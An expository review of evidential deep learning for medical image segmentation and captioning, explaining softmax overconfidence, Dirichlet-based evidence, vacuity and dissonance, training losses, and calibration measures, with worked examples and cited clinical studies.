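# Evidential uncertainty in medical image segmentation and captioning, and whether it tracks error

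## Confidence and error in medical image models

Evidential deep learning trains a neural network to output a measure of the evidence behind each prediction. It is a form of uncertainty quantification, the branch of machine learning that estimates how far a prediction can be trusted. In medical imaging, researchers have applied it mostly to segmentation, which assigns every point in a scan to a class such as tumour or background, and in a few studies to automatic captioning. The measure is useful only if the evidence is low where the prediction is wrong.

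In radiotherapy, the treatment beams follow an outline of the target on a scan. If an automatic outline cuts inside the tumour along one edge, tissue beyond the line may get too little radiation, and nothing on the screen marks the error, because the wrong stretch of line looks exactly like the correct ones. A physician has to review the outline before treatment, and *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the error that review corrects. The study chose 13 stretches of outline in bladder cancer patients where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm, and 13 physicians corrected the outlines without knowing which algorithm had produced them. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the stretch that started further from the truth was still further from it after correction. On average, about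 70% of the original error remained, ranging from 43% for the best physician to essentially all of it for the worst.

The missed pockets of tissue were small (a median of 1.4% of the target), but with a 3 mm safety margin, 23% of them still received less than 95% of the intended dose after correction. Software had carried these outlines over from an earlier scan, using AI-drawn bladders and rectums as guides, so no segmentation network drew the faulty edge, though networks do make errors of that size. In *Consistency evaluation and performance optimization of deep learning-based auto-contouring for nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, two networks outlined throat tumours in 30 patients, and the distance containing 95% of the boundary errors averaged 22 mm for one network and 16 mm for the other.

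Wrong suggestions similarly sway radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside what they believed was an AI's opinion. When that opinion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. Flagging doubtful cases would plausibly help, but only if the software can identify them correctly.

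### What the models take in and put out

A segmentation model takes in a scan as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel in a 2D image or each voxel (a small volume element) in a 3D scan. A CT scan of 100 slices at 512 by 512 has about 26 million voxels, and the model gives each one a score for every class. The class with the highest score becomes the voxel's label, and the boundary between labels becomes the outline.

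The usual measure of quality is the Dice score, the overlap between a predicted region A and a reference region B:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The Dice score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions). It averages over the whole region, so it can hide a local error. If a tumour fills 10,000 voxels and the model misses 500 of them, all along one edge, the Dice score is still 0.97. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two experienced oncologists outlined the prostate by hand in 15 patients and agreed with each other at a Dice score of only 0.78. When both edited the same AI outline instead, agreement rose to 0.89. However, the edited outlines were generally no closer to an expert consensus than the hand-drawn ones, so part of the extra agreement may come from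 the shared AI outline.

A captioning model generates text from an image one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it scores every entry in a fixed vocabulary, adds one of the high scorers to the sentence, and uses the longer sentence as part of its next input. One wrong choice, such as "left" for "right", can reverse the clinical meaning while the sentence stays fluent.

Both kinds of model normally end in a softmax layer. For each voxel or word position the network computes one unbounded number per class, called a logit and written $z_k$ for class $k$. Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

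$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, logits of 4 and 1 give softmax scores of 0.95 and 0.05. Logits of 14 and 11 give the same scores, because softmax depends only on the difference between logits. The scores look like probabilities, and people tend to read them that way.

### Why a wrong answer can score high

Softmax produces class scores that sum to 1 for any input. A network trained to separate tumour from healthy tissue in brain scans will still divide the score for every pixel of a knee X-ray between those two classes. It could give each class 0.5, but ordinary training on brain scans does not teach it to. Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) write in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, that a high softmax score does not show that the case is familiar to the model.

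Training also pushes scores upwards. Cross-entropy, the standard objective for classification, penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the score it gave the correct class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower this penalty by raising its scores further, and that larger networks have more capacity to do so.

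Overconfidence is a greater problem in segmentation. Tumours occupy a tiny part of most scans, so developers often train directly on the Dice score, which copes well with that imbalance. Lux, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond scalar losses*, showed that under Dice training a voxel's pull on the network is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its tumour score. The pull vanishes when $p$ is near 0 or 1, whether or not the answer is right, so training barely corrects confident mistakes. If the network cannot distinguish ten voxels, seven of them tumour, it must give all ten the same score. Under cross-entropy the opposing pulls balance at 0.7, the correct proportion. Under Dice training they balance only at 0 or 1, so a network that settles at 1 is certain about all ten and wrong about three. When Lux and colleagues altered the training signal so that each voxel's pull grew with its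 error, the largest gap between score and accuracy in any band of scores fell from 0.32 to 0.15 on a set of mammograms, and the Dice score rose from 0.65 to 0.74.

Networks can also be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. They proved that an input moved far enough from the training data in almost any direction enters a final, unbounded region, where the gap between the logits keeps growing and the top softmax score approaches 1. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but the same technique did find noise images that received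 high scores.

An out-of-distribution image is one unlike the training data. In a hospital, such images can be ordinary. Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, deliberately gathered routine scans with pacemakers, artificial hips, spacer implants and a collapsed lung to test a commercial outlining program. An image from a different scanner, or of a disease absent from the training set, would also count.

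### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. For example, a model that gives 1,000 voxels a tumour score of 0.9 each is calibrated at that score if about 900 of them are tumour. If only 700 are, the model is overconfident, and a clinician who trusts the score will expect about 100 errors when there are 300.

In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared a small, old network with a 110-layer one on everyday photographs. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the deeper one was more accurate but much more overconfident. According to *VOLTA* (2026), a 2021 comparison found that some newer designs, including vision transformers, are both accurate and well calibrated. Medical segmentation has been slower to improve. In *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and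 colleagues (2025) still found overconfidence in a brain tumour model trained on Dice and cross-entropy. They reduced it on four datasets by adding calibration error to the training objective, though the variant with the largest reduction often lost some segmentation accuracy.

To show where the edge of a radiotherapy outline is wrong, the scores have to separate the voxels the model gets wrong from those it gets right, as well as being calibrated. If 2% of the voxels in a set of scans are tumour, a model that gives every voxel a tumour score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because the score is the same everywhere.

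### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a dispute

Most of the literature divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the image itself, and more training data would not remove it. For example, *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy* notes that lung tumours lying against the tissue in the middle of the chest lack contrast with it, and that even experts draw the target differently. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data should reduce. A network trained only on patients with natural hips has epistemic uncertainty about scans of metal hips, and a few hundred scans with implants would probably remove it.

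Several recent papers argue that the intuitive division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not hold up as usually stated. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers use the two words for at least four different things and attach several incompatible formulas to each. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) gives an example in which the data have ruled out every candidate model except two, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain.

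*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. It constructs a case in which the standard formula classes all the uncertainty as epistemic, yet no amount of further data from the same source reduces it, while a single observation from elsewhere removes it. A hospital version might be a disease that looks different on a new scanner, where a few scans from that scanner would help more than a million from the old one. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises a defence of the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which is that it can stand as long as its user states what is allowed to change, such as more data, extra image types or a richer model. The same uncertainty may then be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another. That seems reasonable, but it means that a reader learns little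 from a map labelled "epistemic uncertainty" until someone has said what would reduce it.

### Repeated computation, or a single pass

The two established ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty both involve running the computation several times and measuring how much the answers vary.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) introduced Monte Carlo dropout in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on any few of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through many times with different units missing, and took the average as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. They showed mathematically that this approximates a Bayesian model, which keeps a distribution over possible networks.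 The method works on any network already trained with dropout, without retraining, but it requires more computation at prediction time. Tan, Wang and Mcbeth (2024), in *Uncertainty-Error correlations in Evidential Deep Learning models for biomedical segmentation*, used 30 passes per image, which is 30 times the arithmetic of an ordinary prediction. With enough hardware, the passes can run in parallel and take less than 30 times as long.

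*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. An ensemble consists of several networks, five by default, with the same design and training data but different random starting weights and data order. Its prediction is the average of their scores. If five networks give an edge voxel tumour scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.05, the average is 0.62, and the disagreement is visible, as it would not be from a single network's score. If all five wrongly give the voxel a high score, the average is also high. All five networks must be trained, stored and run, so training and prediction both take about five times the computation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the ensemble's uncertainty was as good as or better than that of approximate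 Bayesian methods, and that it was higher on unfamiliar inputs. Young more recently proved that, in two idealised training regimes, the disagreement reflects how the networks were trained and initialised and does not measure how much there is left to learn.

The evidential approach needs one network and one pass, with no sampling. The network's last layer outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of softmax scores, and a short formula converts those amounts into a prediction and an uncertainty. This is useful for 3D scans, where even a single pass takes a lot of computation, and in settings like adaptive radiotherapy, where the patient lies on the treatment table while the software runs. *A Review of Uncertainty Estimation and its Application in Medical Imaging* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) recommended exploring the approach for medical image classification for these reasons,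 and described the dropout methods that dominated the field as inefficient.

Evidential uncertainty takes little computation to estimate, but it is of little use unless the model is more likely to be wrong about a voxel or word when its uncertainty is high. A radiation oncologist looking at a coloured uncertainty map needs to know whether this is true. When Tan and colleagues surveyed the earlier evidential work on medical segmentation in 2024, they found no study that had shown directly that the uncertainty estimates line up with the model's errors on test scans.

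## How a network outputs a Dirichlet distribution

An evidential network needs to differ from an ordinary segmentation network only in its last layer and its training objective. In *Towards Reliable Medical Image Segmentation by utilizing Evidential Calibrated Uncertainty*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2023) attached their evidential method, DEviS, to four convolutional networks and a transformer, the two main families of image model.

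### From logits to evidence

For each voxel, the last layer still computes one logit $z_k$ per class. In place of softmax, it then converts each logit separately into a non-negative number $e_k$, the evidence for class $k$. Three functions are in common use:

$$\text{ReLU: } e_k = \max(0, z_k) \qquad \text{softplus: } e_k = \log(1+\exp z_k) \qquad \text{exponential: } e_k = \exp z_k$$

A logit of 5 becomes 5 under ReLU, 5.01 under softplus and 148 under the exponential. A logit of −5 becomes exactly 0 under ReLU and about 0.007 under the other two. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method with ReLU, and DEviS uses softplus.

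With $K$ classes, the rest is arithmetic:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad b_k=\frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

The $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and $S$ is its total strength. The expected probability $\hat p_k$ replaces the softmax score, and the voxel is assigned the class with the highest $\hat p_k$. The belief $b_k$ is the share of the total strength that comes from evidence for class $k$. The vacuity $u$ is the remaining share, which comes from the 1 added to each class, so the beliefs and the vacuity sum to 1. The expected probability equals the belief plus an equal share of the vacuity, $\hat p_k = b_k + u/K$.

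Unlike softmax scores, these outputs depend on the size of the logits as well as on the gap between them. Under ReLU, logits of 4 and 1 give an expected probability of 0.71 for the leading class and a vacuity of 0.29, while 14 and 11 give 0.56 and 0.07. Under the exponential, the expected probabilities (0.94 and 0.95) stay near the softmax score of 0.95, but the vacuity falls from 0.03 to about two in a million. The choice of function therefore affects both outputs. (A network trained with a different function would also learn different logits, so these figures compare the formulas and not two finished models.)

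### What the distribution describes

A softmax output for three classes is one set of probabilities, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A Dirichlet distribution covers every possible set, and gives each a density:

$$D(\mathbf{p}\mid\boldsymbol{\alpha}) = \frac{1}{B(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k-1}$$

Here $B(\boldsymbol{\alpha})$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. If the evidence is zero for every class, each $\alpha_k$ is 1 and the density is the same for every set of class probabilities. As evidence increases, the density concentrates around the expected probabilities.

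Adding evidence works like counting. Suppose an observer starts from the flat distribution and then sees 42 labelled voxels, of which 40 are tumour, one is oedema (the swelling around a tumour) and one is healthy tissue. Bayes' rule turns the flat distribution into a Dirichlet with parameters 41, 2 and 2. An evidence vector of [40, 1, 1] for a new voxel thus describes what an observer would know after seeing 42 comparable voxels. However, the network computes the 40 from learned weights instead of counting voxels, so the number behaves like a count only if training has made it do so.

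### Three voxels

The table works through three voxels from an imagined brain scan, with the classes in the order tumour, oedema, healthy tissue.

| | Voxel A | Voxel B | Voxel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 40, 1, 1 | 20, 20, 2 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Dirichlet parameters | 41, 2, 2 | 21, 21, 3 | 1.5, 1.2, 1.1 |
| Total strength | 45 | 45 | 3.8 |
| Expected probabilities | 0.91, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.07 | 0.39, 0.32, 0.29 |
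| Beliefs | 0.89, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.04 | 0.13, 0.05, 0.03 |
| Vacuity | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.79 |
| Dissonance | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Aleatoric variance (tumour) | 0.079 | 0.243 | 0.189 |
| Epistemic variance (tumour) | 0.0018 | 0.0054 | 0.050 |

The worked example in the DEviS paper by Zou and colleagues uses the same evidence as voxel A, but it lists the raw evidence values of 40, 1 and 1 as the beliefs. These values cannot be beliefs, because the beliefs and the vacuity of 0.067 must sum to 1. Dividing the evidence values by the total strength of 45 gives the beliefs in the table.

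Voxels A and B have the same vacuity because they have the same total evidence. But the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class at voxel A, while at voxel B it has equally strong evidence for tumour and oedema and splits the probability evenly between them. Voxels like B would be expected along a blurred boundary between two tissues, and a map coloured by vacuity alone would make them look as safe as voxel A.

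Dissonance is the measure that catches this. In the form Zheng and Yu (2023), in *Evidential Interactive Learning for Medical Image Captioning*, use, it is

$$\text{diss} = \sum_{k} b_k\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq k} b_j\left(1-\frac{|b_j-b_k|}{b_j+b_k}\right)}{\sum_{j\neq k} b_j}$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the balance between two classes. It is 1 when their beliefs are equal and 0 when one of the beliefs is zero. For each class, the formula averages its balance against the other classes, weighted by their beliefs, and multiplies the result by the class's own belief. In voxel B, the balance between tumour and oedema is 1, while the balance of either with healthy tissue is only 0.18. Tumour and oedema each contribute 0.41 and healthy tissue contributes 0.008, for a total of 0.83. In voxel A, the balance between tumour and each other class is 0.05, so the total is also about 0.05.

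Dissonance can never exceed the total belief, which is one minus the vacuity. Voxel C has a vacuity of 0.79, so its dissonance could be at most 0.21, however evenly its evidence were split. The two measures therefore cannot both be high, and a map meant to show every doubtful voxel needs both, or some combination of them.

Ordinary softmax scores would also reveal the uncertainty at voxel B, since the expected probabilities show an even split. But they cannot distinguish voxel B from a voxel with no evidence for healthy tissue and almost none for the other two classes. The evidential output also indicates why the network is uncertain, which matters if the remedies differ. For example, more training data might help with voxel C, and another type of scan with voxel B.

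### Variances, and how vacuity relates to them

The Dirichlet distribution also gives an aleatoric and an epistemic variance for each class. If the probability of tumour were known to be $p$, the remaining uncertainty about the label would be that of a biased coin, $p(1-p)$. The aleatoric variance is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the Dirichlet distribution, and the epistemic variance is the spread of $p$ itself. Tan and colleagues give both in closed form:

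$$u_a = \frac{\alpha_k(S-\alpha_k)}{S(S+1)}, \qquad u_e = \frac{\alpha_k(S-\alpha_k)}{S^2(S+1)}$$

The two formulas differ only by a factor of $S$, so for every class

$$K\,\frac{u_e}{u_a} = \frac{K}{S} = u$$

Vacuity is thus the number of classes times the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance. For tumour in voxel C, 3 × 0.0498 / 0.189 gives the expected 0.79. The two variances add up to $\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)$, the total uncertainty about the label.

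Because vacuity is a ratio, it can rank the uncertainty of voxels differently from epistemic variance. Voxels A and B have the same vacuity, but the epistemic variance of voxel B is three times as large. From most to least uncertain, the voxels rank C, B, A by epistemic variance and B, C, A by aleatoric variance. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), an evaluation of uncertainty estimates in two-class models, uses another summary, the standard deviation of the Dirichlet, which is the square root of the epistemic variance. It is 0.04 for voxel A, 0.07 for voxel B and 0.22 for voxel C. Tan and colleagues remark that most evidential studies had missed that the method contains several notions of uncertainty, so it helps to check first which one an "uncertainty map" displays.

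### Where the formulas come from

*Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024) traces the vocabulary of belief and evidence from Arthur Dempster's work of 1968 through Glenn Shafer's of 1976 to Audun Jøsang's subjective logic. Dempster–Shafer theory assigns portions of belief, called masses, to sets of possible answers as well as to single answers. For example, an expert could put 0.6 on tumour, 0.3 on "tumour or oedema" and the remaining 0.1 on the full set of classes to represent not knowing. The theory also has a rule for combining masses from independent sources.

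Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* describes subjective logic, which represents one person's belief as an "opinion". An opinion usually consists of a belief for each class, an uncertainty mass, and a base rate, which is the probability assigned to each class before seeing any evidence. Each opinion corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution. The evidential networks described here assign mass only to single classes and to the full set of classes, so they cannot express "tumour or oedema, but certainly not healthy". *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) defines vacuity, dissonance and several other properties of an opinion.

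The 1 that the method adds to each class's evidence is the product of a base rate and a prior weight. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general relation, which in terms of evidence is $\alpha_k = e_k + a_k W$, where $a_k$ is the base rate and $W$ is the prior weight, a positive number. Equal base rates and $W = K$ give the familiar $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. With $W = 1$ instead, the same evidence would give voxel A a total strength of 43 and an uncertainty mass of 1/43, or 0.02. Vacuity also depends on the number of classes. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, 40 units of evidence for one class leave a vacuity of 0.2, three times that of voxel A. A vacuity threshold chosen for a three-class model should therefore not be carried over to a ten-class one.

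### Training without labels for evidence

An expert's outline gives the class of each training voxel, but no dataset records how much evidence the network should assign to it. The training objective therefore has to make the network produce sensible evidence from class labels alone.

Sensoy and colleagues take an ordinary loss and average it over the Dirichlet distribution. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The average squared error then has a simple form:

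$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sq}}=\sum_{k}\left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2+\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

The squared difference measures the error in the expected probabilities, and the fraction is the epistemic variance again. Voxel A has a loss of 0.015 if it really is tumour and 1.75 if it is oedema. A voxel with no evidence has a loss of 0.83 whatever its true class, so a confident mistake is penalised about twice as heavily as having no evidence. Sensoy and colleagues proved that the error falls when the network adds evidence to the correct class or removes some from the strongest wrong one. They also proved that the variance is always smaller than the error, so fitting the labels takes priority over reducing the variance.

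The same averaging applied to cross-entropy gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}=\sum_k y_k\left[\psi(S)-\psi(\alpha_k)\right]$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large inputs. Here voxel A costs 0.09 if it is tumour and 3.4 if it is oedema, against 1.5 for a voxel without evidence. Zou and colleagues train DEviS with this version. Zheng and Yu use a third, which replaces $\psi$ with the logarithm itself. It equals $-\log \hat p_k$ for the correct class, the ordinary cross-entropy of the expected probability, so it is indifferent to how much evidence lies behind that probability. Evidence of [40, 1, 1] and of [19.5, 0, 0] both give tumour an expected probability of 0.91 and the same loss, though the second vacuity is twice the first. Sensoy and colleagues preferred the squared error because the two logarithmic versions produced excessively high beliefs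 and were less stable, and Tan and colleagues also found it the most effective for segmentation.

### The penalty on misleading evidence

Fitting the labels leaves some evidence in the wrong places. Sensoy and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. A network may learn that a large loop is evidence for a zero, and then meet a few sixes with the same loop. If there are only a few, it can get a lower loss overall by keeping the evidence for zero and accepting the errors. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for an image that the network cannot classify correctly, so they added a penalty:

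$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sq}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[D(\mathbf{p}\mid\tilde{\boldsymbol\alpha})\,\big\|\,D(\mathbf{p}\mid 1,\dots,1)\big], \qquad \tilde\alpha_k = y_k + (1-y_k)\,\alpha_k$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. The adjusted parameters $\tilde\alpha_k$ reset the correct class to 1 and leave the others alone, so the penalty touches only the evidence for wrong classes. It compares what is left with the flat distribution of zero evidence. The divergence has a closed form, in which $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial:

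$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{\Gamma\left(\sum_k \tilde\alpha_k\right)}{\Gamma(K)\prod_k\Gamma(\tilde\alpha_k)}+\sum_k(\tilde\alpha_k-1)\left[\psi(\tilde\alpha_k)-\psi\left(\sum_j\tilde\alpha_j\right)\right]$$

If voxel A is tumour, the adjusted parameters are 1, 2 and 2, and the divergence is 0.32. If it is oedema, they are 41, 1 and 2, and the divergence is 4.3.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Sensoy and colleagues raise it gradually, as $\lambda_t = \min(1, t/10)$, where $t$ is the number of complete passes through the training data. A network gets most images wrong at the start, and a full penalty would push the evidence for those images towards zero before the network could learn useful features.

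Tan and colleagues later set the penalty's weight to 0.20, and Zou and colleagues set it to 0.02. A divergence of 4.3 thus adds 4.3 to the loss in the 2018 setting, 0.86 in Tan's and 0.09 in Zou's. These figures are only roughly comparable, because Zou's method, DEviS, adds the penalty to a cross-entropy loss and the other two add it to a squared error. Still, the weight must affect how uncertain the trained network appears, and the class labels do not determine what it should be. Later theoretical work proved the stronger result that the loss does not determine how much evidence the network outputs.

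Segmentation models usually need more than these two terms. Tan and colleagues found that the squared error and the penalty gave uncertainties that tracked error well, but for many settings the Dice score was markedly below that of an ordinary network. Adding a Dice loss, weighted 0.15 for heart scans and 0.01 for prostate scans, removed this difference. Lux and colleagues showed that Dice training is itself a source of overconfidence, so adding this loss is a compromise.

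DEviS adds a Dice loss and a term that acts directly on the vacuity. This term penalizes high vacuity at voxels the network labels correctly and low vacuity at voxels it labels wrongly. Early in training, nearly all the weight is on the mislabeled voxels, and by the end it has shifted to the correct ones. This is the most direct way to make uncertainty track error, but the network learns about errors only from the training scans. A network that fits those scans closely makes few errors there, and they may not resemble the ones it makes on a new patient.

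### Early results, and voxels that teach the network nothing

In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues tested the method on small everyday images. As they rotated a handwritten 1, an ordinary softmax network classified it as a 2 and then a 5 with high scores, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. When they trained networks on digits and tested them on letters, the evidential network's outputs were closer to an even split over all classes than those of dropout or a deep ensemble. On five classes of photographs, its accuracy was 83%, compared with 84% for dropout, 79% for the ensemble and 76% for plain softmax.

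To treat all methods alike, Sensoy and colleagues compared them using the entropy of the expected probabilities rather than vacuity. This entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and any softmax network can provide it. They used vacuity in a separate test, where accuracy rose towards 100% as they lowered the uncertainty threshold above which they discarded predictions. Their results are therefore better evidence that the training objective reduces overconfidence than that vacuity has an advantage over simpler measures.

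Pandey and Yu (2023) reported in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* that an evidential network with ReLU evidence and the squared-error loss reached only 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes. An ordinary softmax network scored almost 40 percentage points higher. They traced the problem to the function that produces the evidence.

Training adjusts a logit in proportion to the gradient of the loss, which includes the slope of the evidence function as a factor. For ReLU, this slope is zero at any negative logit. If every logit for an image is negative, the image has zero evidence for all classes and changes nothing in the network, even though its label is available. The network therefore cannot learn from the images for which it has the least evidence. The penalty on misleading evidence makes this worse, because it can move an image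 towards zero evidence but cannot bring it back.

Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) extended the analysis in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*. To demonstrate the effect, they trained a ReLU evidential network on four handwritten digits, without the penalty. A softmax network of the same design learned all four, but the evidential network learned only two because it had moved the other two into the region of zero evidence.

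Softplus and the exponential never reach zero, so some signal always remains, though it fades as the logit becomes more negative. Pandey and colleagues proved that the exponential gives the larger signal when all logits are negative, but there it is at most twice as large as with softplus, and at a logit of −5 it is less than 1% larger. The difference is much larger when the network has strong evidence for the wrong class. Suppose voxel A is oedema. Under the logarithmic loss that Zheng and Yu use, the signal that should lower the tumour logit is 1/45 (0.02) with ReLU, almost the same with softplus, and 40/45 (0.89) with the exponential.

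To restore learning at zero evidence, Pandey and colleagues add a term that raises the correct class's logit whenever it is negative. The term's strength equals the vacuity, so it is strongest when there is no evidence and weakens as evidence increases. They also propose an evidence function that is exponential for negative logits and linear for positive ones, which keeps the evidence from growing too quickly.

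These experiments used photographs, not scans. The weakness is probably milder in segmentation, where models typically separate two to four classes. Under ReLU or softplus, the signal at a wrong class can reach $1/K$ with $K$ classes, which is 0.25 for four classes and 0.01 for 100. ReLU can still block learning at a voxel with any number of classes.

Captioning is the difficult case because $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 10,000 entries, the added 1s contribute 10,000 to the total strength, so a word needs evidence of 9,998 before its expected probability reaches one half. Zheng and Yu's captioning system avoids this for medical keywords by making a separate yes-or-no prediction for each one, so that $K$ is 2.

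### Other ways to output a distribution

Researchers had applied evidence theory to neural networks well before 2018. In *Evidential Machine Learning*, Denœux (2026) describes a design he first published in 2000 and has since applied to tumour segmentation. The network learns a set of prototypes, which are typical points in its internal feature space, each with a degree of membership in every class. A prototype contributes strong evidence when the voxel's features are close to it and almost none when they are far away. The remaining mass is assigned to the full set of classes and represents ignorance, so a voxel far from all prototypes has high ignorance by construction. A Dirichlet output layer doesn't guarantee this, because its learned weights can produce large evidence for an unfamiliar voxel.

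A more recent variant applies to models that output an image instead of labels, for instance by removing noise from a low-dose CT scan. Sizemore and Liang (2026), in *PULSE*, predict a Beta distribution, the two-class case of the Dirichlet, for each pixel. Their output layer produces a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\nu$, which define the parameters $\alpha = \mu\nu$ and $\beta = (1-\mu)\nu$. The mean is the predicted pixel value, and the uncertainty is the variance:

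$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{1+\nu}$$

A pixel with a mean of 0.5 has a variance of 0.083 if $\nu$ is 2 and 0.0025 if $\nu$ is 100. The formula is the same as for the epistemic variance above, with $\nu$ in place of $S$, but in PULSE the distribution describes the pixel's brightness, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, whereas in an evidential segmentation model it describes an unknown probability that no one observes. The true brightness is known for every training image, so Sizemore and Liang can train PULSE by maximising the probability of the observed pixels, with no added 1s and no penalty on evidence. They class the uncertainty in this output as aleatoric, whereas Sensoy and colleagues call vacuity epistemic.

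## How uncertainty is checked against error

Whether a model's uncertainty tracks its errors involves three questions. Are its probabilities calibrated, meaning that on average they match how often the predictions are correct? Within a scan, is uncertainty higher at wrong voxels than at correct ones, so that a coloured map shows where mistakes are likely to be? Across patients, is uncertainty higher for poor outlines, so that a department knows which to review first? Each question has its own measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

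### Calibration error and easy voxels

Expected calibration error sorts voxels into bins by confidence, usually 10 or 15 bins of equal width. In each bin it compares the average confidence with the accuracy, which is the share of voxels the model labelled correctly. It then averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

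Here $B_m$ is the set of voxels in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of voxels. Two other measures need no bins. With two classes, let $p_i$ be the tumour score of voxel $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the voxel is tumour and 0 if it is not. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood are

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2, \qquad \text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

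Lower is better for calibration error, the Brier score and negative log-likelihood. The last two depend on accuracy as well as calibration. If 2% of voxels are tumour, a model that gives every voxel a tumour probability of 0.02 has a calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.0196. A model that could tell tumour from healthy tissue would get a much lower Brier score. Negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. When the probability given to the wrong class rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the voxel's Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.998, while its log-likelihood penalty rises from 2.3 to 6.9.

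All three are averages over voxels, and in most scans nearly all the voxels are easy. Suppose a scan has a million voxels, of which 980,000 lie far from any tumour. The network labels all of these correctly with a confidence of 0.999. The other 20,000 lie along the tumour's edge, where the network's confidence is 0.85 but it is right only 65% of the time. The expected calibration error is

$$0.98\times 0.001+0.02\times 0.20=0.005$$

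The calibration error looks excellent, as do the Brier score of 0.005 and the negative log-likelihood of 0.016, but confidence is 20 percentage points too high everywhere a clinician might need to correct the outline. Doubling the number of easy voxels by including more air around the patient would lower the calibration error to 0.003 without any change to the model.

Jungo and Reyes (2019), in *Assessing Reliability and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Medical Image Segmentation*, trained the same kind of network on 3D brain tumour scans and on photographs of skin lesions. Calibration error was 0.9% on the brain scans and 7.3% on the photographs, and they attributed the lower figure to the larger amount of background in a 3D scan. Calibration errors from different datasets, or from studies that crop their scans differently, are therefore hard to compare.

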